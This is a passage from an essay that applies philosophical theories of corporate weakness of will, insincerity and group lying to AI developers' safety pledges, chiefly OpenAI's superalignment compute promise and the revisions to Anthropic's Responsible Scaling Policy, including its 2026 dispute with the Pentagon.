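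Unlike the engineer who defies her company, these recruiters still act for the company's reasons, the ones it had when it set up the routine. They may barely know that the executives have decided anything else. Silver allows for honest accidents, and he suggests asking how often they happen and how much is at stake. Seven years without improvement suggest a failing that the company should have dealt with.

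Silver's other case is a simplified version of the Volkswagen scandal. The company doesn't care about the environment, but it adopts a policy of meeting fuel efficiency standards because the law requires it. It then finds that cheating on the tests is easier, and cheats. Silver offers several explanations without choosing one. Perhaps the policy never motivated the people who had to follow it, or the desire for profit was stronger. The company may have abandoned its resolution without formally saying so. Or its practices of cutting costs and tampering with test equipment may have been so ingrained that the new policy made no difference.

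Habit seems a poor explanation of the real Volkswagen scandal. The company installed software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. People had to design and conceal that software, so this was hardly inattention, though long practice in cutting costs may have made the idea come more easily. Silver's account of routines fits Chairs 4 All much better.

This explanation has similar trouble with OpenAI. If the company's existing procedure for allocating processors favoured whatever would help the next product, a promise from the top would change nothing until somebody changed that procedure. This could explain why the promised fifth was not set aside at the start. But the superalignment team reportedly asked for more repeatedly, and each request would have reminded the leaders of the promise. The refusals fit better with Silver's remark, in a footnote, that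 people in a firm can respond directly to the pressure to cut costs or raise revenue, even after the firm has centrally decided on a course that does the opposite.

### Silver's objections to Pettit

Silver thinks Pettit's account is too narrow. Pettit imagines people who take part in the group's decisions, know what it has to do, and defy it for reasons of their own. In a company, the people who fail to carry out a decision often had no say in it, act for the company's reasons, and don't know clearly enough what it requires.

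Pettit can answer part of this. He allows that someone can belong to a group without voting, by knowingly going along with its procedures when he could leave or object. So a recruiter without a vote can still choose between the company and himself. But a recruiter who has never heard of the diversity policy isn't making that choice, so Silver is right that Pettit has described only one route to weakness. Pettit's conditions for akrasia allow other routes and might still cover Chairs 4 All, unless the company's ignorance of its own hiring counts as a blind spot. If it does, the company was not working normally, and Pettit would have to say it wasn't akratic. This is awkward for him, because large companies nearly always have blind spots.

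The other objection is that Pettit defines akrasia too broadly. As Silver reads him, akrasia is merely failing to act in a way that the agent in some sense recognizes as required, which would include compulsive behaviour. But this overlooks Pettit's requirement of normal conditions, which explicitly excludes "ineradicable compulsions". A treatable compulsion might still count as akrasia, but Pettit's definition is stricter than Silver suggests.

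Silver is more convincing when he asks whether a company whose employees go their own way is weak or just not in control. A man isn't weak because somebody else moved his arm. On Silver's best reading of Pettit, which is Aristotelian, the group has reached a decision but has nothing like a desire that would move its members to carry it out. Silver also proposes looking at how much control the company had over the conduct and how much it should have had, since total control of employees would be oppressive. He admits he has no general method for dividing responsibility between a company and its rogue employees, and calls this one of the hardest questions for anyone who holds companies responsible. This question matters less in OpenAI's case, because a company's leadership normally has a great deal of control over who gets its processors.

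### Whether good design prevents weakness

French thought companies would be less prone to weakness than people are, because their structure can be changed. According to French, they can be "specifically built to override human weakness of will". Unlike Chip, who can't redesign his brain before the party, a company can rewrite its procedures before it faces temptation. It can, for example, require two signatures for a decision that one tired manager might get wrong.

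Silver replies that companies may well be capable of this, but most aren't built that way. Volkswagen surely had many rules about how its employees should behave, but they restrained it no better than Chip's principles restrained him.

He also doubts that a company could remove its employees' weakness, because what counts as weakness depends on each person's own judgement. An employee who believes that, all things considered, she ought to quit may be showing weakness by coming to work and doing her job efficiently, which few employers would want to correct. Even employees with no personal weakness could keep following an outdated routine.

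Closer supervision is expensive and can invade employees' privacy. Silver also cites work suggesting that ethics programmes focused on control may leave people less able to handle unfamiliar moral situations. He would rather have managers turn a resolution into a detailed strategy, explain it to everyone who has to carry it out, and check whether the company's other policies reward the opposite. For example, a salesperson might be told that safety comes first but be paid entirely according to this quarter's sales.

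Hernandez Flowerman's examples raise a difficulty for French. The rules of the US Senate are deliberately designed procedures, and in her view they help to prevent the country from acting. Structure can therefore cause weakness of will as well as remedy it. French could reply that those rules are badly designed or serve another purpose. He claims only that an organization *can* be built to resist temptation, and OpenAI's pledge doesn't contradict that. If the company had guaranteed the superalignment team a fixed number of processors each quarter, and had required a board vote to take them back, it would have had something like the structure French had in mind.

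### Whether weakness has to feel like anything

People who give in to temptation usually feel a pull beforehand, brief pleasure, and then guilt. Most philosophers who hold companies responsible don't think that companies are conscious, so on their view, companies can't be weak-willed if weakness of will requires these feelings.

Silver thinks the feelings are typical of human weakness but not essential to it. Most explanations of Chip's lapse require only that he gave up a resolution or didn't act on a judgement he had reached. A strong craving is one possible cause. Chip might equally have weighed his incentives and overvalued what he could have immediately, which requires a bias but no particular sensation. A company can have the same bias in its budget if it counts this quarter's revenue in full and next year's losses hardly at all. Regret isn't needed either, since people don't always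 regret their lapses, and a company can apologize without feeling sorry.

Silver also mentions an even less demanding version that doesn't require mental states. On this version, a company is weak-willed if it had most reason to do something, was in a position to act on that reason, and failed to. This seems to require too little, because an agent would count as weak-willed even if it had never formed the judgement or made the resolution it supposedly betrayed.

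None of this will persuade Velasquez, who holds that only a conscious mind can have intentions. Silver accepts that it won't, and addresses those who already believe companies can make judgements.

Silver reports a theory on which compulsion differs from weakness of will because it involves certain feelings of discomfort. On that theory, if companies have no feelings, they could be weak-willed but never compulsive, so they may lose compulsion as an excuse. Executives who say their company had no choice would have to mean something other than compulsion.

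### How a company might talk itself out of a resolution

Silver describes resolving to run every day and then, tired after the first run, telling himself that running is probably bad for the knees. People often do this, partly because they need to appear rational to themselves. He thinks companies do it much less, because they have no ongoing train of thought about themselves. If auditors showed the executives of Chairs 4 All how badly the company had done, the executives probably wouldn't answer that it had acted well and merely forgotten to update its mission statement.

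AI developers have done something fairly close to this. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave public reasons for rewriting the policy. In its answer to the senators, OpenAI kept its pledge but interpreted it to mean that the superalignment team had no special claim to the promised fifth of compute. Both companies argued that the conduct critics objected to was consistent with their values.

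Published reasons don't refute Silver by themselves. The company may have changed its policy because it had already found good arguments for doing so, which wouldn't be weakness. Or it may have decided for commercial reasons and written the explanation afterwards for outsiders, without persuading itself of anything. It did what the tired runner does only if the arguments influenced its decision and it accepted them because they were convenient. Internal documents could help distinguish these cases. For instance, an argument would look less like an excuse if staff had pressed it before the promise became expensive.

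Still, Silver probably underestimates how often companies rationalize, at least when they have made precise promises. Chairs 4 All can ignore the vague mission statement on its website for decades, but a developer whose policy requires it to pause at a stated threshold has to stop, openly break the rule, or find a reason to change it. Companies' lack of an inner voice is also less of an obstacle to rationalizing than Silver supposes. Pettit argues that a group has to think of its commitments as "ours" to act on them at all, and executives can exchange memos about what "we" really meant. Silver concedes in a footnote that a firm's management can wrongly abandon a resolution because it received a distorted picture of some opportunity.

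*Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* (Szanto 2017) describes how groupthink could produce such a distorted picture. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for what happens when members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about appraising their options realistically. One of his examples is a clinic where about 30 heavy smokers met to help each other stop. When one man announced that he had stopped, the others treated him as an outsider, and after a heated discussion they agreed that smoking was an almost incurable addiction. They applauded when he eventually told them that he had gone back to two packs a day and would not try to stop again until after the last session.

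Szanto calls this a spiral. The group weakened the man's resolve, and his relapse then confirmed the group's belief that nobody could stop. This differs from what Pettit and Silver describe, because the members lead each other away from the group's purpose without anyone defying the group or failing to notice that purpose.

Szanto points out that the smokers were not a group agent, since each wanted to stop for himself. His example of a bank is closer to an AI developer. The members of the bank's risk management unit jointly play down risks they have acknowledged to be high, because they want the profit. Each member makes it easier for the others to do the same, and so do euphemisms, such as calling a risky investment a "standard financial challenge".

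Janis thought groupthink more likely when a group is loyal, cut off from outside experts, under stress, and has little hope of finding a better option than the one its leader prefers. Such a group considers few alternatives, doesn't re-examine the risks of its preferred option, and makes no plans in case that option fails. Szanto adds that discussion groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows, which at an AI developer could be one engineer's worrying test result.

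A leadership team hurrying to release a model could easily meet several of these conditions. But there is no good public evidence that groupthink explains OpenAI's refusals, and a study of a smokers' clinic is weak evidence about a large company. Closeness can also have the opposite effect. In another study that Szanto cites, smokers who had daily contact with a partner from their clinic group came to dislike smoking more and had fewer withdrawal symptoms. The researchers thought the contact led members to value the group more and absorb the norms its leader conveyed. At a developer whose leaders praised people for delaying a launch, the same pressure to agree might help the company keep its promises.

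## The view that the pledges were never sincere

Divided members, old routines and groupthink can all explain how a company fails to carry out a resolution, but only if the company made one. People who think AI developers' pledges were insincere usually argue from incentives. A developer gives up nothing on the day it publishes a promise to pause. The promise may win over researchers who would otherwise refuse to work on dangerous technology, reassure customers, and give legislators a reason to wait. If the developer can also withdraw the promise at any time, it has reason to make one whatever its intentions, so outsiders learn little about those intentions from the promise.

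### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI developers would pause at a dangerous threshold and half would not. Publishing a promise to pause is worth $10 million in goodwill to either kind, so they all publish one. A reader should still put the chance that a given developer would pause at 50 percent. If a fifth of the insincere developers don't publish one, the promise becomes weak evidence of sincerity. Out of 100 developers, 50 sincere and 40 insincere ones now make it, so the chance rises to 50 in 90, or about 56 percent.

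Now suppose that every developer that makes the promise must also deposit $50 million, which it loses if it passes the threshold without pausing. A sincere developer expects to get its deposit back because it intends to keep the promise. An insincere one expects to end up $40 million worse off, so it does not make the promise, and only sincere developers do. The deposit is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would expect to lose more than it gained by doing it.

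Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. Friends who lose each other in a railway station can trust each other's messages, because neither gains by lying about where they are. Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so outsiders may learn something from a pledge. But they learn least about what they most need to know, which is what the developer will do when a pause would be very expensive.

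Breaking a scaling policy also did a company some harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on April 1, 2026, thinks it was good for safety that Anthropic had a record of treating its "softly binding" commitments as damaging to break. But the harm has to be large compared with what the company gains by breaking the promise. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it got unfriendly headlines and a good deal of anger from people who had trusted it, which seems small next to what it would lose by pausing.

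### Group lies and group bullshit

Calling a company insincere implies that its real beliefs or intentions differ from its stated ones. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey used this distinction in 2020 to criticize popular theories of group belief. She describes a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is addictive and harmful. Because of the money at stake, they adopt the official position that it is neither, and they advertise accordingly. Most people would say that the company is lying. But according to some theories, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its view, so the company believes its own advertisements and can't be lying.

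In Lackey's other case, an oil company announces after a spill that the chemicals it is using to disperse the oil are safe. Its managers agreed on this statement because it was useful, without caring whether it was true. Lackey calls this "group bullshit", following Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who say what they think is false, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true.

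In her own account, roughly, a group believes something if enough of its operative members (the ones whose decisions count) believe it and their reasons for believing it fit together. A group lies if it says something it believes is false in order to deceive.

Her cases are about facts, but the distinction also applies to promises. A developer's promise to pause is a lie if its leaders intended all along to keep going. It is bullshit if they published it for effect and never asked themselves whether they would pause. Bullshit is probably easier to drift into, because a promise about a model that may not exist for years doesn't force anyone to decide now whether they would pause.

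Lackey's challenge seems to be a problem for Pettit, who thinks that a group's authorized voice determines what the group believes and intends. If publishing a policy were enough to give a company the intention to follow it, no company could publish one insincerely. Silver replies in a footnote that Lackey's objections don't work against more directly functionalist theories. On those theories, a tobacco company that quietly sets money aside for cancer lawsuits shows that it believes smoking causes cancer, whatever it advertises. Pettit, as a functionalist, can similarly say that a company never intended to follow a policy that had no influence on anyone's decisions.

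Other philosophers have replied to Lackey's account of lying. Neri Marsili (2023) objects that it can't separate lying from misleading. In his view, a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true, and it can lie without meaning to deceive anyone. Säde Hormio (2022) looks for narrative coherence, meaning that an honest statement should fit what the group already knows and how it has acted, or the group should have a credible explanation for the mismatch. Outsiders can check at least some of this, which is more practical than trying to find out what directors privately think.

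### What the critics said, and when

The best-known accusations against Anthropic came after it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022, employees justified working at Anthropic by saying it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Bloom wrote that the company later abandoned this commitment, that the scaling policy became its safety story instead, and that the policy "too has caved". Mowshowitz quotes both.

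Less is on record from before the rewrite. Someone who took part in a conversation between Yudkowsky and Anthropic staff at a 2024 conference later wrote that he had made predictions of this kind there, but a reader who looked for a written version couldn't find one. At least one critic, Mikhail Samin, did state his view publicly beforehand, in a November 2025 essay arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

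Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who defended the company, thought there was a substantial chance that its commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability of a pause was about zero.

The sceptics predicted better, but correctly predicting that a promise will fail doesn't show that it was insincere. Bloom says he foresaw years ago that "competitive pressures would erode any and perhaps all commitments". Pressure can only erode a commitment that exists, so he is describing something closer to weakness of will, or to compulsion by competition, than to insincerity. Yudkowsky's word "empty" is closer to a charge of insincerity, though a policy can also be empty because the people who wrote it were naive about what they would do.

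The more direct evidence is what employees told people. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him up before they passed the Sirens. Some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the original version of the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that this person clearly hadn't read it, and quoted the line "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only meant that the original was clear about where the lines were, not that the lines would never move.

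Other people had a different impression. Habryka concedes that the text always allowed revisions. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, had described them to him as something weaker. Robert Long suggested that the scaling policy resembled the earlier talk about not pushing the frontier. The official position didn't strictly entail a promise, but the company gave a strong impression of one and benefited from it. In Marsili's terms, that would be misleading rather than lying.

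The benefits were probably large. Mowshowitz writes that many people who worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which a company could acceptably carry on if it would stop when its models became too dangerous. Habryka adds that employees got social licence to work at Anthropic, and that many senior employees became extremely rich.

Yet he also asks who could have deceived these employees, since they had helped to draft the policy. If the drafters sincerely thought they had bound themselves, then at least some of Anthropic's operative members believed the promise, and on Lackey's account the company comes closer to having meant it. The more earnest those dozen conversations were, the weaker the case that the company lied. The case that the promise was bullshit is less affected, because researchers can be sincere about a pause that the people with the final say have never seriously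 considered.

The policy may have stopped constraining Anthropic even before the company rewrote it. Mowshowitz thinks that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic was already mostly deciding by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. If so, the rewrite made the stated rule match the company's practice. He credits the company for admitting this in advance instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release.

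### Two tests of sincerity

Silver uses two tests to separate weakness of will from "disingenuous corporate marketing". The first is the company's record of keeping its word, and the second is how well the lapse fits its strategy. He relates the second test to Hormio's idea of coherence. He also says people will reasonably doubt a statement if the company has done nothing to implement it.

Anthropic does fairly well on implementation. Even critics acknowledge that it built and applied the stricter safeguards its policy required for more capable models, so the policy affected what the company did. How closely developers followed their policies in detail is a separate question. But because those safeguards let Anthropic keep releasing models, they show that it was willing to spend money on safety, not that it was willing to stop releasing them.

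Past conduct is an imperfect test of sincerity. A company that intends to break the one promise that is hard to keep has reason to keep the easier ones first, because a good reputation makes the hard promise more valuable. A bad record can result from weakness of will as well as insincerity. Someone who has vowed every January for ten years to give up smoking may have meant it every time. For a promise to pause, there may be no relevant record, since the company might have to act on it only once.

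The test of strategy can easily become circular. Outsiders mostly infer a company's strategy from what it does, so if it releases a model it promised to hold back, they can conclude that releasing models was its strategy all along. The test is also hard to apply to Anthropic, whose declared strategy has always involved both building leading models and making AI safer, so either a pause or a release would fit it. And a pledge that serves a company's interests can still be sincere. A company that sells itself as trustworthy may find it profitable to be trustworthy, at least until keeping its promises becomes more expensive.

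So it helps to look for cases where keeping a promise was expensive and the company could see the expense coming.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Such a case arose in the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) already used Claude widely, including on classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

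Amodei refused on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the department treated Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in another.

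The next day, Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors, and the firms they work with, from doing any business with Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Letters dated March 3 formally designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first such designation of an American company. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

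On March 9, Anthropic sued in two federal courts over two designations the department had made under different statutes (Anthropic, 2026). In California, a judge provisionally blocked one designation on March 26. In August, the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one.

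The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted the department's security argument. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a current military operation overseas had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. (Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations, which is hard to reconcile with such a dispute.) Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably do so, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

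### How much the refusal cost

A $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. By September, the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan (2026) lists this among the prospectus's most striking warnings in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

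These losses look modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so the lost contract was worth about 5 percent of that amount. The ban was also narrower than Hegseth's first order. The government acknowledged that military contractors could still use Claude commercially, and civilian agencies began to regain access on April 3, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

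But a signal's cost should be judged by what the company could expect when it acted, and on February 26 Anthropic couldn't know that a court would intervene a month later. If Hegseth's order had stood as written, every business that supplied the Pentagon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company said in court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic could probably have avoided most of this risk by signing.

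An insincere company might also have refused if it expected to benefit from doing so. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests that the stand was popular among the people Anthropic most wants to hire. Perhaps its own staff would have left if it had given in. But these benefits were much less certain than the threats, and the private record matches the public one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, court-released emails between Amodei and the department's undersecretary, Emil Michael, show that they were fighting about the guardrails and not about access to the model. A company that had adopted the limits purely for show would have had an obvious chance to trade them away in private.

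The two courts disagree about why the department excluded Anthropic. The appeals court held that it did so because the company refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. If that is right, Anthropic incurred the designation by keeping the limits. If the California judge is right that the designation was retaliation, it may have been partly a response to Anthropic's speech, which would make it slightly weaker evidence of how much the company valued the limits.

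The limits were also narrow. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, uses records that The Intercept sued to obtain to describe close ties between the military and several developers, including Anthropic. In his own statement, Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, and accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He objected that current models aren't reliable enough to power them. Anthropic was defending two exceptions to a large military business that it wanted to keep, though this doesn't make the refusal insincere.

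### Refusing a use and pausing development

The refusal is strong evidence against the claim that all of Anthropic's stated values are marketing. It is much weaker evidence that the company ever meant to pause, because a company can be sincere about one promise and not another. Refusing the Pentagon's terms risked losing one customer, possibly many, but Anthropic could keep training better models and selling them to everyone else. Pausing development would threaten its position at the frontier, on which nearly all its revenue and influence depend.

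The Pentagon's demand was also easier to recognize as a test. The Pentagon named the two limits, set a date and demanded an answer, so everyone would have noticed if the company had given in. No outsider can force a developer to decide whether to pause in the same way. The company has to declare for itself that its model has crossed a threshold, usually on ambiguous evidence and while hoping that it hasn't.

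Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the refusal but sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promising to take one later. That seems right, because Amodei knew roughly what he was being asked to give up when he refused, whereas the people who wrote a scaling policy in 2023 were guessing about a sacrifice their successors might have to make.

Anthropic no longer asks outsiders to believe that it would pause alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its October 2026 prospectus, and treats slowing frontier AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together. A critic who thinks the old promise was insincere has little basis for calling this position insincere, because it commits the company to so little.

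## The view that dropping a pledge can be reasonable

A developer can make a promise sincerely and later find good reasons to drop it. Holden Karnofsky thinks Anthropic had such reasons in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause. He helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its scaling policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he is "affirmatively excited" about the new policy, unlike the many people who accepted it with regret.

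Whether he is right depends partly on what Anthropic had promised, and the company had been rewording that since 2024.

### The promise in versions 1.0 to 2.2

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, groups of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what those models would be like. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up.

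Anthropic also meant the thresholds to persuade others. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to urge governments and other companies to act. It recognized that it probably couldn't manage some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but loosened many of the rules around it. It replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. The company also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

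Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin in version 1.0. It then extended the deadline and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were plausible, since rushed tests are often bad and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence, but it had also found both rules hard to follow.

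Version 2.1, from March 2025, split the AI research threshold in two. A model would cross AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied level 3 safeguards to a model. It changed a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a technically skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company argued that at this level the main danger was users tricking the model into helping them, which doesn't require theft. Karnofsky says that some people had believed the standard covered such employees, and that meeting it in the time available would have been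 unrealistic.

None of these revisions changed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### How the escape clause widened

The policy also contained an escape clause from the start. METR had suggested one in 2023, in case cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones raced ahead. Under METR's proposal, a developer could carry on if it thought the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

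Anthropic's original clause was narrower. Williams and Freund quote it in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organization GovAI. Under it, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The clause would not have covered an ordinary competitor with a good product and weak safeguards.

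Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. METR had wanted developers to exhaust such efforts before using the clause, but Anthropic could now start them afterwards.

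Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might relax if competitors didn't match them. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document", but Mowshowitz thinks this change goes well beyond updating one. He argues that the old clause letting Anthropic relax its safeguards was for emergencies, whereas the company now holds back only if everyone relevant agrees to.

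Anthropic never invoked the old clause. It wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fall short | No general duty, though Anthropic promises delays in a few situations that depend on its rivals |
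| Future safeguards | Safety levels for two steps beyond current models | Specific plans for the next step only |
| Protection against theft by states | Part of the company's own level 4 | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that the company has dealt with the risks, once a model reaches AI R&D-4 | No duty at AI R&D-4, and a list of safety goals at a threshold close to AI R&D-5 |
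| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, giving the overall risk and covering some unreleased models |
| Planning | No equivalent | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |
| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments | Independent review of a Risk Report, if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information |

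Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still includes strict safeguards for the most capable models, but as recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following" alone. The Roadmap goals are also "not hard commitments". Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain level 3 whatever its competitors did. But it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped all mention of cyberattacks, which it had previously only been assessing. Williams and Freund point out that the policy gives no reason for this.

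By July, Anthropic had made four smaller revisions. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can elect most of Anthropic's directors, ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cut the number of staff entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports. All regular-clearance employees had been entitled to them, but the company now promises only that at least 200 people will see each one.

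Anthropic had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. Version 3.1 explained that AI progress itself had to double in speed, which is a much stricter requirement. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold gain. At double the speed, they would make two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes.

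### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky first argues that it proved hard to tell when a model was dangerous. By early 2026, Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that someone could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish.

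He calls this the "grey zone". A company could spend years in it, unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. METR wrote its escape clause on the assumption that at some point a developer could announce an immediate danger and governments would respond. Karnofsky now thinks that a company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky then argues that the higher safeguards were out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached AI R&D-5 or a similar threshold for weapons, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well do so within two years. The research organization RAND has described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except to pause, potentially for years, or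 to restrict the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks either would be a mistake while Anthropic's rivals continued.

The prospect of a pause also made honest assessment harder. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would require it to stop, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models weren't capable enough to cross a threshold or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he didn't want its staff to keep working under that pressure.

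Finally, Karnofsky thinks people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he does better trying to beat his own record than the world record. His main example is Anthropic's effort to stop people getting help with weapons through jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Engineers had to build filters and keep them running cheaply, other staff had to handle customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partner companies had to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes they cooperated because the policy had made the goal public and the leadership supported it. By contrast, preparing for level 4 meant choosing between long shots and small improvements, while hoping the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

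He also explains why Anthropic didn't wait until it had to pause. The old rules were already distorting its work every day, and staff couldn't follow both those rules and a more realistic plan. If the company had used the escape clause at the last moment, other developers might have concluded that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### New information or the old temptation

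Holton considers it reasonable to revise a resolution in response to new information, but weak-willed to revise it by giving in to the temptation it was meant to defeat. Suppose Chip resolved to avoid chocolate because of a blood test. He can reasonably eat the chocolate if he learns that the laboratory mixed up his sample with someone else's, but he is weak-willed if he eats it because it looks better than he expected. The temptation for an AI developer is to keep the revenue and the technical lead it would lose by pausing.

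Karnofsky's point about ambiguous tests passes most easily. By running its tests, Anthropic learned how little they could settle, and it worded the research threshold three different ways in under five months, which suggests that the difficulty was real. But this is a better reason for changing the thresholds than for dropping the pause. In 2025 the company responded to the same uncertainty by applying stricter safeguards to a model it couldn't show to be safe, and in principle it could also pause when it can't show that a model is safe. Nobody knows whether governments would ignore a pause based on uncertain evidence, because no leading developer has tried one.

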